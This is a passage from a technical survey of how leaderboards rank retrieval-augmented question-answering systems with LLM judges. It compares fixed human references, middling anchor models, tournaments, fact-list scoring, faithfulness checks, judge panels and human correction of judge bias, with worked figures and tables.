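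A small judge was then trained on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without the verdicts that caused circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Removing those verdicts made the small judge much more consistent, reducing its non-transitivity from 64.3% to 50.5%, but barely improved its agreement with people, which rose from 66.5% to 67.1%.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) studied questions that need an explanation of several sentences, which makes its test closer to LFRQA. Full circles occurred 4.7% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge choosing at random would produce them at least 25% of the time, so the last two rates are high. Yet all three judges matched human preferences about equally often, on 68% to 69% of questions.

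This problem may have largely disappeared with newer judges. *CompareDR* (2026) evaluates systems that search for information and write long research reports. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and results averaged over both orders, only 34 of 11,305 sets of three reports (0.3%) formed a full circle. RAG-QA Arena judges each pair in one random order, so its rate would probably be higher even with the same judge. The opening example contains no circles, so a low rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

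### Twenty baselines, twenty rankings

Xu, Ruis and colleagues also tested how much the choice of reference affects a whole leaderboard. They ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different one of them as the reference each time. Only four models (20%) kept the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings.

Counting the models that change places may overstate how much the ranking changes. If one model drops from fifth place to tenth, the five models below it each move up by one, so six models change places because of one result. The figures show that exact places are unreliable, but not that a strong model often ends up below a weak one.

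The models' overall win rates formed no circles when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Circles appeared when the judge saw each pair in one random order and gave a single verdict, as in RAG-QA Arena. For example, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B. RAG-QA Arena has 20 times as many questions, so chance should cause fewer circles there.

### Why middling references work best

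Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested which kind of reference produces the best rankings. On Arena-Hard, they used each of the 22 models in turn as the fixed reference, or anchor. Five judges also compared every pair of models directly, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare each anchor's ranking with the ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

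The table shows five anchors from the paper's full list for the judge DeepSeek-V3. With 22 models, a ranking could reverse up to 231 pairs.

| Anchor | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Pairs reversed | Tau with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
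| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, both did poorly as anchors. Models near the middle, such as Gemma 3 27B, did best. The pattern was similar with the other judges and on AlpacaEval. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo similar to AlpacaEval's own reference came second to last of the 11 anchors tested there, with a tau of 0.782. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B tied for first with 0.964.

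The likely reason is the share of informative comparisons. For N questions and M systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues define it as

I = D / (N × M(M − 1)/2),

where D is the number of times two systems got different verdicts on the same question. In the opening example, I is 20/100, or 20%. Suppose instead that ten systems answer one question, which makes 45 pairs. If the reference beats five of them, 25 pairs have different verdicts. If it beats nine, only 9 pairs do, and if it beats all ten, none do. A very strong or very weak reference therefore reveals little about the order.

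o3 is a clear example because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say this wastes two-thirds of the budget. The informative share is 45.5%, more than the remaining third, because their judges could distinguish a slight loss from a clear one and the share counts that as a difference. With only wins, ties and losses, the share for o3 would be below a quarter among the other models. RAG-QA Arena's judge gives only these three verdicts, so a very strong reference would do more damage there.

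A high informative share doesn't prove that a reference is good. A judge that picked winners by flipping a coin would give two systems different verdicts half the time, but those differences would not reflect the systems' quality. Across the 22 anchors, the informative share accounts for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking, which makes it a useful but incomplete guide.

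The all-pairs ranking may also be wrong, because comparing every pair removes the errors due to the anchor but keeps those due to the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking. Several anchors, including Qwen3 32B, produced rankings with a higher tau.

### Anchor or judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. They base this on a summary table of all five judges, in which the figures for DeepSeek-V3 differ slightly from those in the full list. When the judges compared all pairs, the tau between their rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a spread of 0.181. For a single judge, tau was 0.181 to 0.305 higher with the best anchor than with the worst.

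This comparison slightly favours the paper's conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will normally be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But much of the judges' spread comes from one small model, Qwen3 8B, and without it the spread is only 0.095.

Other judges differ far more. In Han and Kim's study, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across five recent models. A bad judge can do more harm than a bad anchor, but once a leaderboard has a decent judge, choosing the anchor deserves as much attention as improving the judge further.

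### How many questions a ranking needs

Only informative comparisons help to separate two systems, so a test with few of them needs more questions. Suppose the better system wins a share p of the informative comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative comparisons must be about

n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

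Dividing n by the informative share gives the total number of questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues worked this out for their best and worst anchors:

| Split of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Questions needed with o3 Mini | Questions needed with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

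Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55–45 split reliably, whichever anchor it uses. With a typical anchor, a test that accounts for how strongly the judge prefers an answer needs about 930 prompts instead of 1,143, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

In the opening example, A won the informative comparisons by 12 to 8, but a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. If 20% of questions give informative comparisons, detecting a 60–40 split reliably would take 765 questions.

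RAG-QA Arena's full set of 16,100 questions is large enough for most purposes. Even with an informative share of 20%, detecting a 55–45 split takes only about 3,100 questions. The 10–20% sample that Han and colleagues planned for the public leaderboard would have 1,600 to 3,200 questions, which is barely enough even at the upper end. Most single domains would also be too small.

Adding more questions removes only the differences due to chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that once they used around 600 prompts, the average anchor's ranking agreed with the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far lower even with all 750 prompts.

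### How a fixed reference ages

A reference is strong or weak only relative to the systems being ranked, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend recalibrating it as the systems improve. In 2024, LFRQA's human-written answers ranked above all eleven systems, which made them a strong reference like o3, though less extreme. The references that Katsis and colleagues collected also started out ahead of the models tested, so new human references may commonly be stronger than the systems they are used to rank.

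LFRQA's position had reversed by early 2025. Contextual AI's *Datasheet Professional Services* (2025) lists scores above 50% for four systems: the company's own, its best rival, one based on GPT-4o (64.7%) and one based on Llama 3.1 70B (53.3%). GPT-4o had scored about 39% in 2024. Much of its rise must come from the changed settings, so systems can overtake LFRQA even if their language models stay the same.

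Suppose system B is slightly stronger than system A and wins 55% of the informative comparisons. The table shows the effect on the leaderboard as both systems improve relative to the reference. It ignores ties and assumes that A's verdict on a question is unrelated to B's.

| A's win rate | B's win rate | Informative share | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.4% | 44% | 1,400 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 50% | 1,200 |
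| 70% | 74.0% | 40% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 17% | 3,700 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 9% | 7,100 |

LFRQA was still a reasonable reference for the systems of early 2025, whose win rates against it were between 50% and 75%. At higher win rates, it quickly becomes less able to separate systems. At 95%, detecting the same underlying difference between two systems takes almost six times as many questions as at 50%, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 5 points to less than 1.

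The real share of informative comparisons will often be lower than these figures, because systems tend to fail on the same questions, especially when they share a retriever. When that retriever finds nothing useful, most systems probably lose, whatever they write, to an annotator who had the right documents. Systems with different retrievers would fail on different questions, which would make more comparisons informative.

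The judge's errors also matter more as systems' win rates against the reference approach 100%. Suppose a system's answers are better than the reference on 97% of questions, but the judge wrongly records a loss on a tenth of those. The system then has more than three times as many false losses as true ones. The order of the best systems would depend largely on how often the judge misjudges each one.

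A leaderboard that uses a model's answers as its reference can switch to a stronger model, but replacing LFRQA with better human answers would require paying for another round of annotation. After either change, new scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone judges the older systems again against the new reference.

Checking whether a reference still works takes little data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the informative shares of their 22 anchors from only ten prompts and eight models, and the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results. They recommend publishing the informative share with the ranking. For LFRQA, this would show when the reference has become too easy to beat.

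### Reasons to keep a human reference

The best evidence for using LFRQA as the reference is a 2024 test in which Han and colleagues added direct comparisons between all pairs of systems. No system moved more than one place. LFRQA was then stronger than every system, so by Don-Yehiya and colleagues' account it should have been a poor reference. The ranking may have stayed stable because there were far more questions than in Arena-Hard and the systems at the top and bottom were far apart. The test also reused the comparisons with LFRQA, which limits what can be concluded from it.

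Another defence is that averages are steadier than individual verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves argue that hundreds of verdicts dilute the effect of an occasional circular preference, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues' overall win rates support this. The defence addresses circular preferences well, but it doesn't solve the problem in the opening example, where the average never includes the verdicts that could have put B ahead.

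A human reference also makes the score easier to interpret than a middling model does. A buyer can understand what it means for a system to beat human-written answers on 60% of questions, but would need to know Gemma 3 27B to interpret the same win rate against that model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists, but add that the results then support conclusions only about how each system compares with the baseline, not about the order of the systems. By that standard, LFRQA is better suited to testing whether a system can match human answers than to ranking systems.

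The meaning of the score also depends on how representative the human answers are. LFRQA has only one answer per question, and another annotator might have emphasised different points. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested a similar effect by grading systems that write research reports, using questions drawn from expert reports. When the questions came from a single expert report of each type, the ranking correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from the full set of reports in the smaller collections. About ten reports recovered much of the full ranking. This result doesn't transfer directly to RAG-QA Arena, because the expert reports supplied grading criteria and didn't compete with the systems' reports. Differences between annotators should also partly average out over RAG-QA Arena's 16,100 questions.

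The evidence for using middling references all comes from general chat prompts, and nobody seems to have tested such references on retrieval-augmented systems. Han and colleagues' verdicts on all pairs would allow a first test, with each system serving as the reference in turn. If a middling system such as Mixtral 8x7B reproduced the order from the direct comparisons better than LFRQA did, a leaderboard could rank systems by their win rate against that system and report their win rate against LFRQA separately.

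## Other ways to rank retrieval-augmented systems

A leaderboard can also compare its systems directly with one another, or score each system's answers on their own. Each alternative fixes a problem with using a single fixed reference, but has its own drawbacks and errors.

### Tournaments

In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every system with every other, so no single opponent can distort the order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran such a tournament with 20 models on AlpacaEval's questions, computed Bradley-Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Kendall's tau, followed by how many of the 190 pairs it implies are in the wrong order.

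| | One fixed reference | Round-robin tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 0.632 (35 pairs) | 0.684 (30 pairs) |
| With length correction | 0.821 (17 pairs) | 0.863 (13 pairs) |

The tournament put four or five more pairs in the right order, while correcting for length fixed 17 or 18. A leaderboard whose judge favours long answers should therefore correct for length first.

The main drawback is the cost of adding a new system. Xu, Ruis and colleagues reduce it with a method based on Swiss-system chess events, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each match, the method updates the new system's strength score and picks a next opponent with a similar score. Adding the twentieth system takes 5 matches instead of 19. At RAG-QA Arena's 2024 price of $300 per match, that is $1,500 instead of $5,700, though a fixed reference would cost only $300. Without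 length correction, the Swiss-style ranking matched Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as the full tournament's did. Xu, Ruis and colleagues did not test the method with length correction.

A tournament doesn't remove the judge's biases, and it makes a system's score depend on which other systems enter. If the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale, a developer could gain by entering several weak systems that its main product happens to beat easily. Replacing a retired judge model is also more disruptive than with a fixed reference, because the operator has to replay every match with the new judge.

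LFRQA could stay in a tournament as one more competitor, so that the leaderboard would still show how each system compares with human answers.

A tournament can also produce separate ratings for different qualities. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answer medical questions with and without retrieval, then had GPT-4 judge the four sets of answers against each other. Retrieval raised GPT-4's Elo rating for usefulness from 932 to 1271 but lowered its rating for readability from 1180 to 1082, a trade-off that a single score would have hidden. The results for a third quality, medical knowledge, are unclear because the paper's text reports an improvement while its table shows GPT-4's rating falling from 1062 to 696.

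### A small model that imitates the judge

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) is designed to produce the results of a tournament without running most of it. It tested 19 language models on 11,195 questions in 18 languages. Every model received the same Wikipedia passages, so the benchmark measures how well models write answers, not how well systems search.

Comparing all 171 pairs of models on one question with GPT-4o as the judge cost $5 to $10, so the full set of questions would have cost $56,000 to $112,000. Thakur and colleagues ran the comparisons on only 100 questions per language and computed Bradley-Terry scores from the results. They then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict those scores from features that take little compute. The features include whether the answer is in the right language, whether it cites relevant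 passages, whether those passages support it, and how closely it resembles an answer from GPT-4. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, also rated each answer's fluency and its similarity to GPT-4's.

The random forest's rankings had an average tau of 0.909 with GPT-4o's, ranging from 0.825 in German to 0.958 in Swahili. At that average, the two rankings order about 8 of the 171 pairs of models differently. But for each language, the random forest was trained on 17 of the 19 models it ranked, so this mostly shows that it can reproduce scores from its training data.

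A leaderboard needs predictions that work for new models. Thakur and colleagues tested this in seven languages by leaving out four randomly chosen models at a time and measuring R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. R² was 0.83 in Telugu and between 0.41 and 0.50 in four other languages, but only 0.07 in Russian and −0.03 in Japanese. An earlier test gave much better figures, such as 0.97 in English, but it left out only two models, which were easy to tell apart because one was near the top of the ranking and the other near the bottom.

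The features also favor answers like GPT-4's, so a new model would lose points for giving a better but different answer. The method is useful for cheaply extending a tournament to more questions, but the evidence for using it to rank new systems is weak.

### Scoring claims against an answer key

A judge can check an answer claim by claim instead of deciding which answer is better. The LiveRAG challenge did this in May 2025. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) report in *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* that 25 teams each answered 500 questions within two hours. All teams used the same small language model and the same 15 million web documents, so the results mainly reflect how well they searched and wrote prompts.

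The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each reference answer into claims and labelled them direct, useful or useless. Each claim then counted as 1 if the system's answer implied it, 0 if the answer didn't mention it, and −1 if the answer contradicted it. The coverage score was

0.7 × (average over direct claims) + 0.3 × (average over useful claims).

Suppose the reference answer on why a company should go public makes two direct claims, that a listing raises money and that it makes shares easy to trade, and one useful claim about employees' stock options. An answer with both direct claims and nothing about employees gets 0.7. If it also leaves out the claim about trading, it gets 0.35. If it instead states that a listing makes shares harder to trade, it gets 0, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does.

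A second score, relatedness, penalises padding. It is the number of direct claims in the system's answer divided by the total number of direct and useless claims. An answer with two direct claims and one useless claim gets 2/3. The answer's correctness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 2.

More than a dozen annotators then checked the 13 leading teams on 105 questions that all teams had answered. They rated each answer's coverage, relatedness and general quality. The organisers combined these ratings using Borda counts, which give a team points for each rival it outranks.

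| Team | People's score | Judge's score | Place by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 7.71 | 1.121 | 3 |
| RAGtifier | 7.35 | 1.140 | 1 |
| UDInfo | 7.24 | 1.110 | 4 |
| Magikarp | 7.08 | 1.122 | 2 |
| Ped100X | 6.23 | 0.788 | 10 |
| ScaledRAG | 6.07 | 0.887 | 7 |
| HLTCOE | 6.02 | 0.959 | 5 |
| Ragmatazz | 5.47 | 0.892 | 6 |
| PRMAS-DRCA | 5.21 | 0.801 | 9 |
| Hybrid Search with Graph | 5.08 | 0.664 | 13 |
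| RUC_DeepSearch | 5.07 | 0.702 | 12 |
| Graph-Enhanced RAG | 4.80 | 0.777 | 11 |
| Emorag | 4.68 | 0.854 | 8 |

The two sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.88, and Carmel and colleagues conclude that the human evaluation supports the judge. The evaluation does support the division into four strong teams and nine weaker ones, on which people and the judge agreed completely, but they agreed little on the order within each group. The judge reversed 3 of the 6 pairs among the top four and 14 of the 36 pairs among the rest, and guessing would reverse half. Many of these teams have such close scores that neither ranking may be reliable with 105 questions.

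The annotators and the judge used the same reference answers, which a language model had generated from the documents. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the reference answers were right.

RAG-QA Arena could score systems this way without new annotation by using LFRQA as an answer key. This would penalise contradictions and padding more reliably than a single overall verdict. However, it would require several judging steps per answer, and a system could no longer earn coverage points for a true and useful fact that the annotators had missed.

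### Lists of required facts

The best-tested version of this approach comes from TREC, a yearly series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Since 2003, TREC assessors have scored some long answers using "nuggets", which are short facts that a good answer should contain. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

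Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps of the method. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, has GPT-4o go through the relevant documents and build a list of up to 30 facts, each at most 12 words long. A model then decides whether an answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

One of their questions is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Four of the vital facts are that the rulers sold slaves to Europeans, that they waged wars to capture more, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and that the trade could not have reached its scale without the rulers. The model judged that one answer fully supported the first and last facts, partly supported the one about firearms and didn't mention the wars. TREC's preferred score, strict vital recall, counts only full support, so the answer scores 50% on these four facts.

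Scoring answers against a list of facts has an advantage over comparing them with a reference, because anyone can see which facts an answer missed. Every question also helps separate systems, since two answers that would both lose to LFRQA can still score 20% and 60%. RobustQA's marked spans already give RAG-QA Arena something close to the necessary lists, though someone would have to decide which facts are vital.

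AutoNuggetizer's rankings of whole systems agree well with human-based rankings. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau between 0.727 and 0.901 for the 2024 systems, depending on how much of the work people did. Pradeep and colleagues found weaker agreement on individual questions, so the scores are less useful for working out why a system failed.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 22 questions for 20 systems that NIST's assessors checked by hand. The table shows strict vital recall for five of them as models take over more of the work. Assessors edited the lists of facts for the first two columns, but for the last, models also chose the relevant documents and wrote the lists alone.

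| System | People check the answers | Model checks the answers | Everything automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 50% | 41% |
| uema2lab_B4 | 33% | 43% | 37% |
| combined | 32% | 42% | 43% |
| auto_plan | 29% | 39% | 40% |

The model gave all 20 systems higher scores than people did. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues had found models to be stricter than the assessors, so an automatic score is hard to interpret on its own. The ranking was more reliable than the scores. Having a model check the answers reversed the order of 14 of the 190 pairs of systems, and automating everything reversed about 15. But some changes were large. For example, uema2lab_B4 ranked third with human checking and seventh without it.

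Fact lists favor longer answers, because recall rises with every listed fact an answer includes and never falls when it adds unnecessary text. LiveRAG's relatedness score was meant to avoid this problem. TREC limits the length of answers, but systems still differ in how much of the limit they use.

### Faithfulness to the passages

Like RAG-QA Arena's verdicts, scores for correctness or completeness don't show whether an answer comes from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. LiveRAG measured this separately as faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, by checking whether at least one of the first ten passages implied each claim in an answer. The team that came third for correctness in the morning session scored only 0.04 for faithfulness.

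TREC gives each sentence in an answer a score of 1 if its cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 75%, counting only the two sentences with citations, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 50%, counting all three. Upadhyay and colleagues found that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, ranked systems on these measures much as NIST's assessors did.

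FaithJudge, from the search company Vectara, tries to make such checks more accurate by giving the judge examples of unsupported or contradictory statements that people marked in earlier model outputs. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that using these examples to check new answers substantially improves the detection of unfaithful statements. Vectara uses the method for a leaderboard covering summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. The method relies on human annotations, which would probably need regular additions as models start to make different mistakes.

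Faithfulness can't replace the other scores, because a system can be perfectly faithful to useless passages. In LiveRAG's afternoon session, the team that came last for correctness had the second-highest faithfulness score, just behind the winner. A leaderboard would do better to publish faithfulness next to its main score than to rank by it.

### Systems that contain their own judge

Developers increasingly build language models into their systems to choose passages or check drafts. If the leaderboard's judge uses the same model for the same job, a system can be optimised for the judge's mistakes.

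Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz designed a submission to TREC 2024 around its automatic grading, which used a public program called UMBRELA to assess how relevant passages were. The submission came fifth under that grading and 28th when people judged it. In their own experiments, Balog and colleagues found that judge models significantly favoured search systems that use language models to rank documents.

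A system that uses a good judge internally may deserve its higher score, since the judge should be useful there too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) partly supports this. It used UMBRELA to reorder the passages in the systems submitted to TREC, and the systems also improved according to people. Developers therefore have good reason to use such a tool.

But UMBRELA could no longer measure the improvement. Its ranking differed from the human ranking on 18% of pairs of reordered systems, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a standard ranking measure when UMBRELA supplied the judgments, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. The paper recommends that evaluators avoid any procedure that a competing system may contain.

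These experiments are about ranking passages, but the same problem can affect finished answers. A system could write ten drafts and submit the one that RAG-QA Arena's judge most clearly prefers to LFRQA, since the reference answers and the judge's prompt are public. Fact lists are vulnerable too. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a language model wrote the list, a system can often predict it by generating a similar one, then write a sentence for each item. Lists that people write without a model's help are harder to predict, but the paper found only one public RAG benchmark that had them.

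Sharing the judge's model seems to matter less when there is no intent to exploit it. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three judges checked the same answers against the source passages. Judges were no worse at catching planted errors in answers from their own model; the difference of 0.5 percentage points could easily be chance. However, when an answer had avoided the planted error, the judge from the same model objected 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges. A system that shares the judge's model would therefore gain slightly from fewer objections.

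### Human votes and assessors

Having people vote avoids the circularity but is slow. Search Arena collected about 1,800 votes a week at first. Split evenly among the 55 pairs of eleven systems, that would be 33 votes per pair each week. At that rate, collecting the 617 decisive votes needed to detect a 55–45 preference between two systems would take 19 weeks. A Bradley-Terry model would need fewer weeks of votes because it combines evidence from all the pairs.

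Trained assessors should be more careful than Search Arena's voters, who rewarded even irrelevant citations. In 2026, TREC used both fact lists and side-by-side comparisons by assessors, and the two methods gave conflicting results. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe the results for two of their systems, which wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. One used the open model GLM-5 and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

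| | GLM-5 system | GPT-5.6 Sol system |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (17 topics): vital facts | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| First batch: rating from assessors | 1213 | 1063 |
| Second batch (25 topics): vital facts, list by people | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Second batch: vital facts, automatic list | 28.8% | 64.9% |
| Second batch: rating from assessors | 1049 | 1125 |

In the first batch, the GLM-5 system covered fewer of the required facts, but assessors preferred it on 13 of 17 topics. On a topic about school safety, it covered a quarter of the vital facts and won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The other system covered three quarters of those facts, but won 6 of its 14 comparisons and tied two.

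The GLM-5 reports were shorter and much easier to read, but assessors' preference for them was not strongest on the topics where they were most readable or shortest relative to the other system's. Something else about the writing, such as its structure or tone, may have mattered.

The assessors' preference reversed in the second batch, although the difference there could be due to chance. These assessors had to write a list of facts before comparing the reports, which may have led them to value completeness more. The topics were different too, so we can't be sure the list was the reason. On one topic, the GLM-5 system had accidentally replaced its whole report with a single sentence, and it lost all eight comparisons.

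The gap between the two systems was also wider with the automatic list (36 points) than with the human-written one (13 points). Automatic lists may favour long reports. Across the team's seven systems, the correlation between report length and coverage within a topic averaged 0.42 in the first batch and 0.72 with the automatic lists.

Before submitting, the team compared six of its systems with a fixed reference, the organisers' own basic system, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The results predicted the official coverage scores only moderately, with a tau between 0.33 and 0.60. One system won 11% of its comparisons and another won 84%, yet they covered almost the same share of vital facts in the first batch (83.1% and 82.4%). The system with fewer wins wrote reports that were about a quarter shorter. It isn't clear which method was right, since assessors didn't compare these two systems.

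### Panels of judges

The same team found that relying on a single judge can be risky. In a comparison on 20 topics where only the judge changed, one of the team's systems beat the organisers' baseline 17.5% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge by averaging or majority vote. If three judges are each right on 70% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on 78%. If all three are wrong on the same 25% of questions, the majority is right on only 74%. The gain depends on how different the judges' mistakes are, so models from several companies should make a better panel than three versions of GPT-5.6.

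Combining several judges has brought only small gains in practice. RAG-QA Arena's ensemble of three judges agreed with people no better than its best single judge did. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared a more elaborate panel with ten single judges. For the completeness of summaries, the panel's agreement score was 0.48 and the best single judge's was 0.46. For groundedness, meaning support from the source text, the best single judge scored 0.56 and the panel 0.54. Both differences are within the uncertainty of the scores.

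Those comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows in advance which single judge will be best. A panel mainly protects against choosing a bad one. It also reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward its own model family, provided the other members don't share it. Three judges cost about three times as much as one of similar price. No panel can remove a bias that all its members have.

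### Correcting the judge with human verdicts

A small sample of human verdicts can remove even a shared bias. The judge evaluates every question, and people evaluate a random sample of the same questions. The difference between the two on the sample is an estimate of the judge's error, which the leaderboard subtracts from the judge's overall score:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on all questions − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample).

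In the earlier example, system A's true win rate is 40% and system B's is 36%, but the judge ranks B first. Suppose people then evaluate each system on 400 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 16,100 questions | 44.0% | 44.8% |
| Judge, 400 sampled questions | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| People, 400 sampled questions | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Judge's estimated error | +4.0 points | +9.0 points |
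| Corrected win rate | 40.0% | 35.8% |

The correction puts A back in first place. It also adjusts for luck in the sample, which happened to contain questions that suited A.

The corrected result is much less precise than the judge's original score. If the judge is wrong on 20% of the questions for A and 23% for B, the corrected gap of 4.2 points has a margin of error of about ±6.4 points. Reducing that margin to ±4 would take roughly 1,000 human verdicts per system.

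The judge contributes more when its verdicts correlate more closely with people's. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the correlation is low. If the correlation is r and the judge has evaluated far more questions than people have, this version multiplies the variance of the human estimate by about 1 − r². For RAG-QA Arena's original judge, r was 0.54 on GPT-4's answers. At that correlation, adding 16,100 judge verdicts to 700 human verdicts would give about the same precision as 970 human verdicts alone. This is a useful gain, but the judge was still far from replacing people. With a correlation of 0.9, the same combination would match about 3,100 human verdicts.

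The human verdicts also have to cover each system being ranked, because the judge's error differs between systems. With three annotators per question, as in RAG-QA Arena's original test, 1,000 questions would require 3,000 human verdicts for each new system. A leaderboard could collect them only for the few top systems whose order is in doubt.
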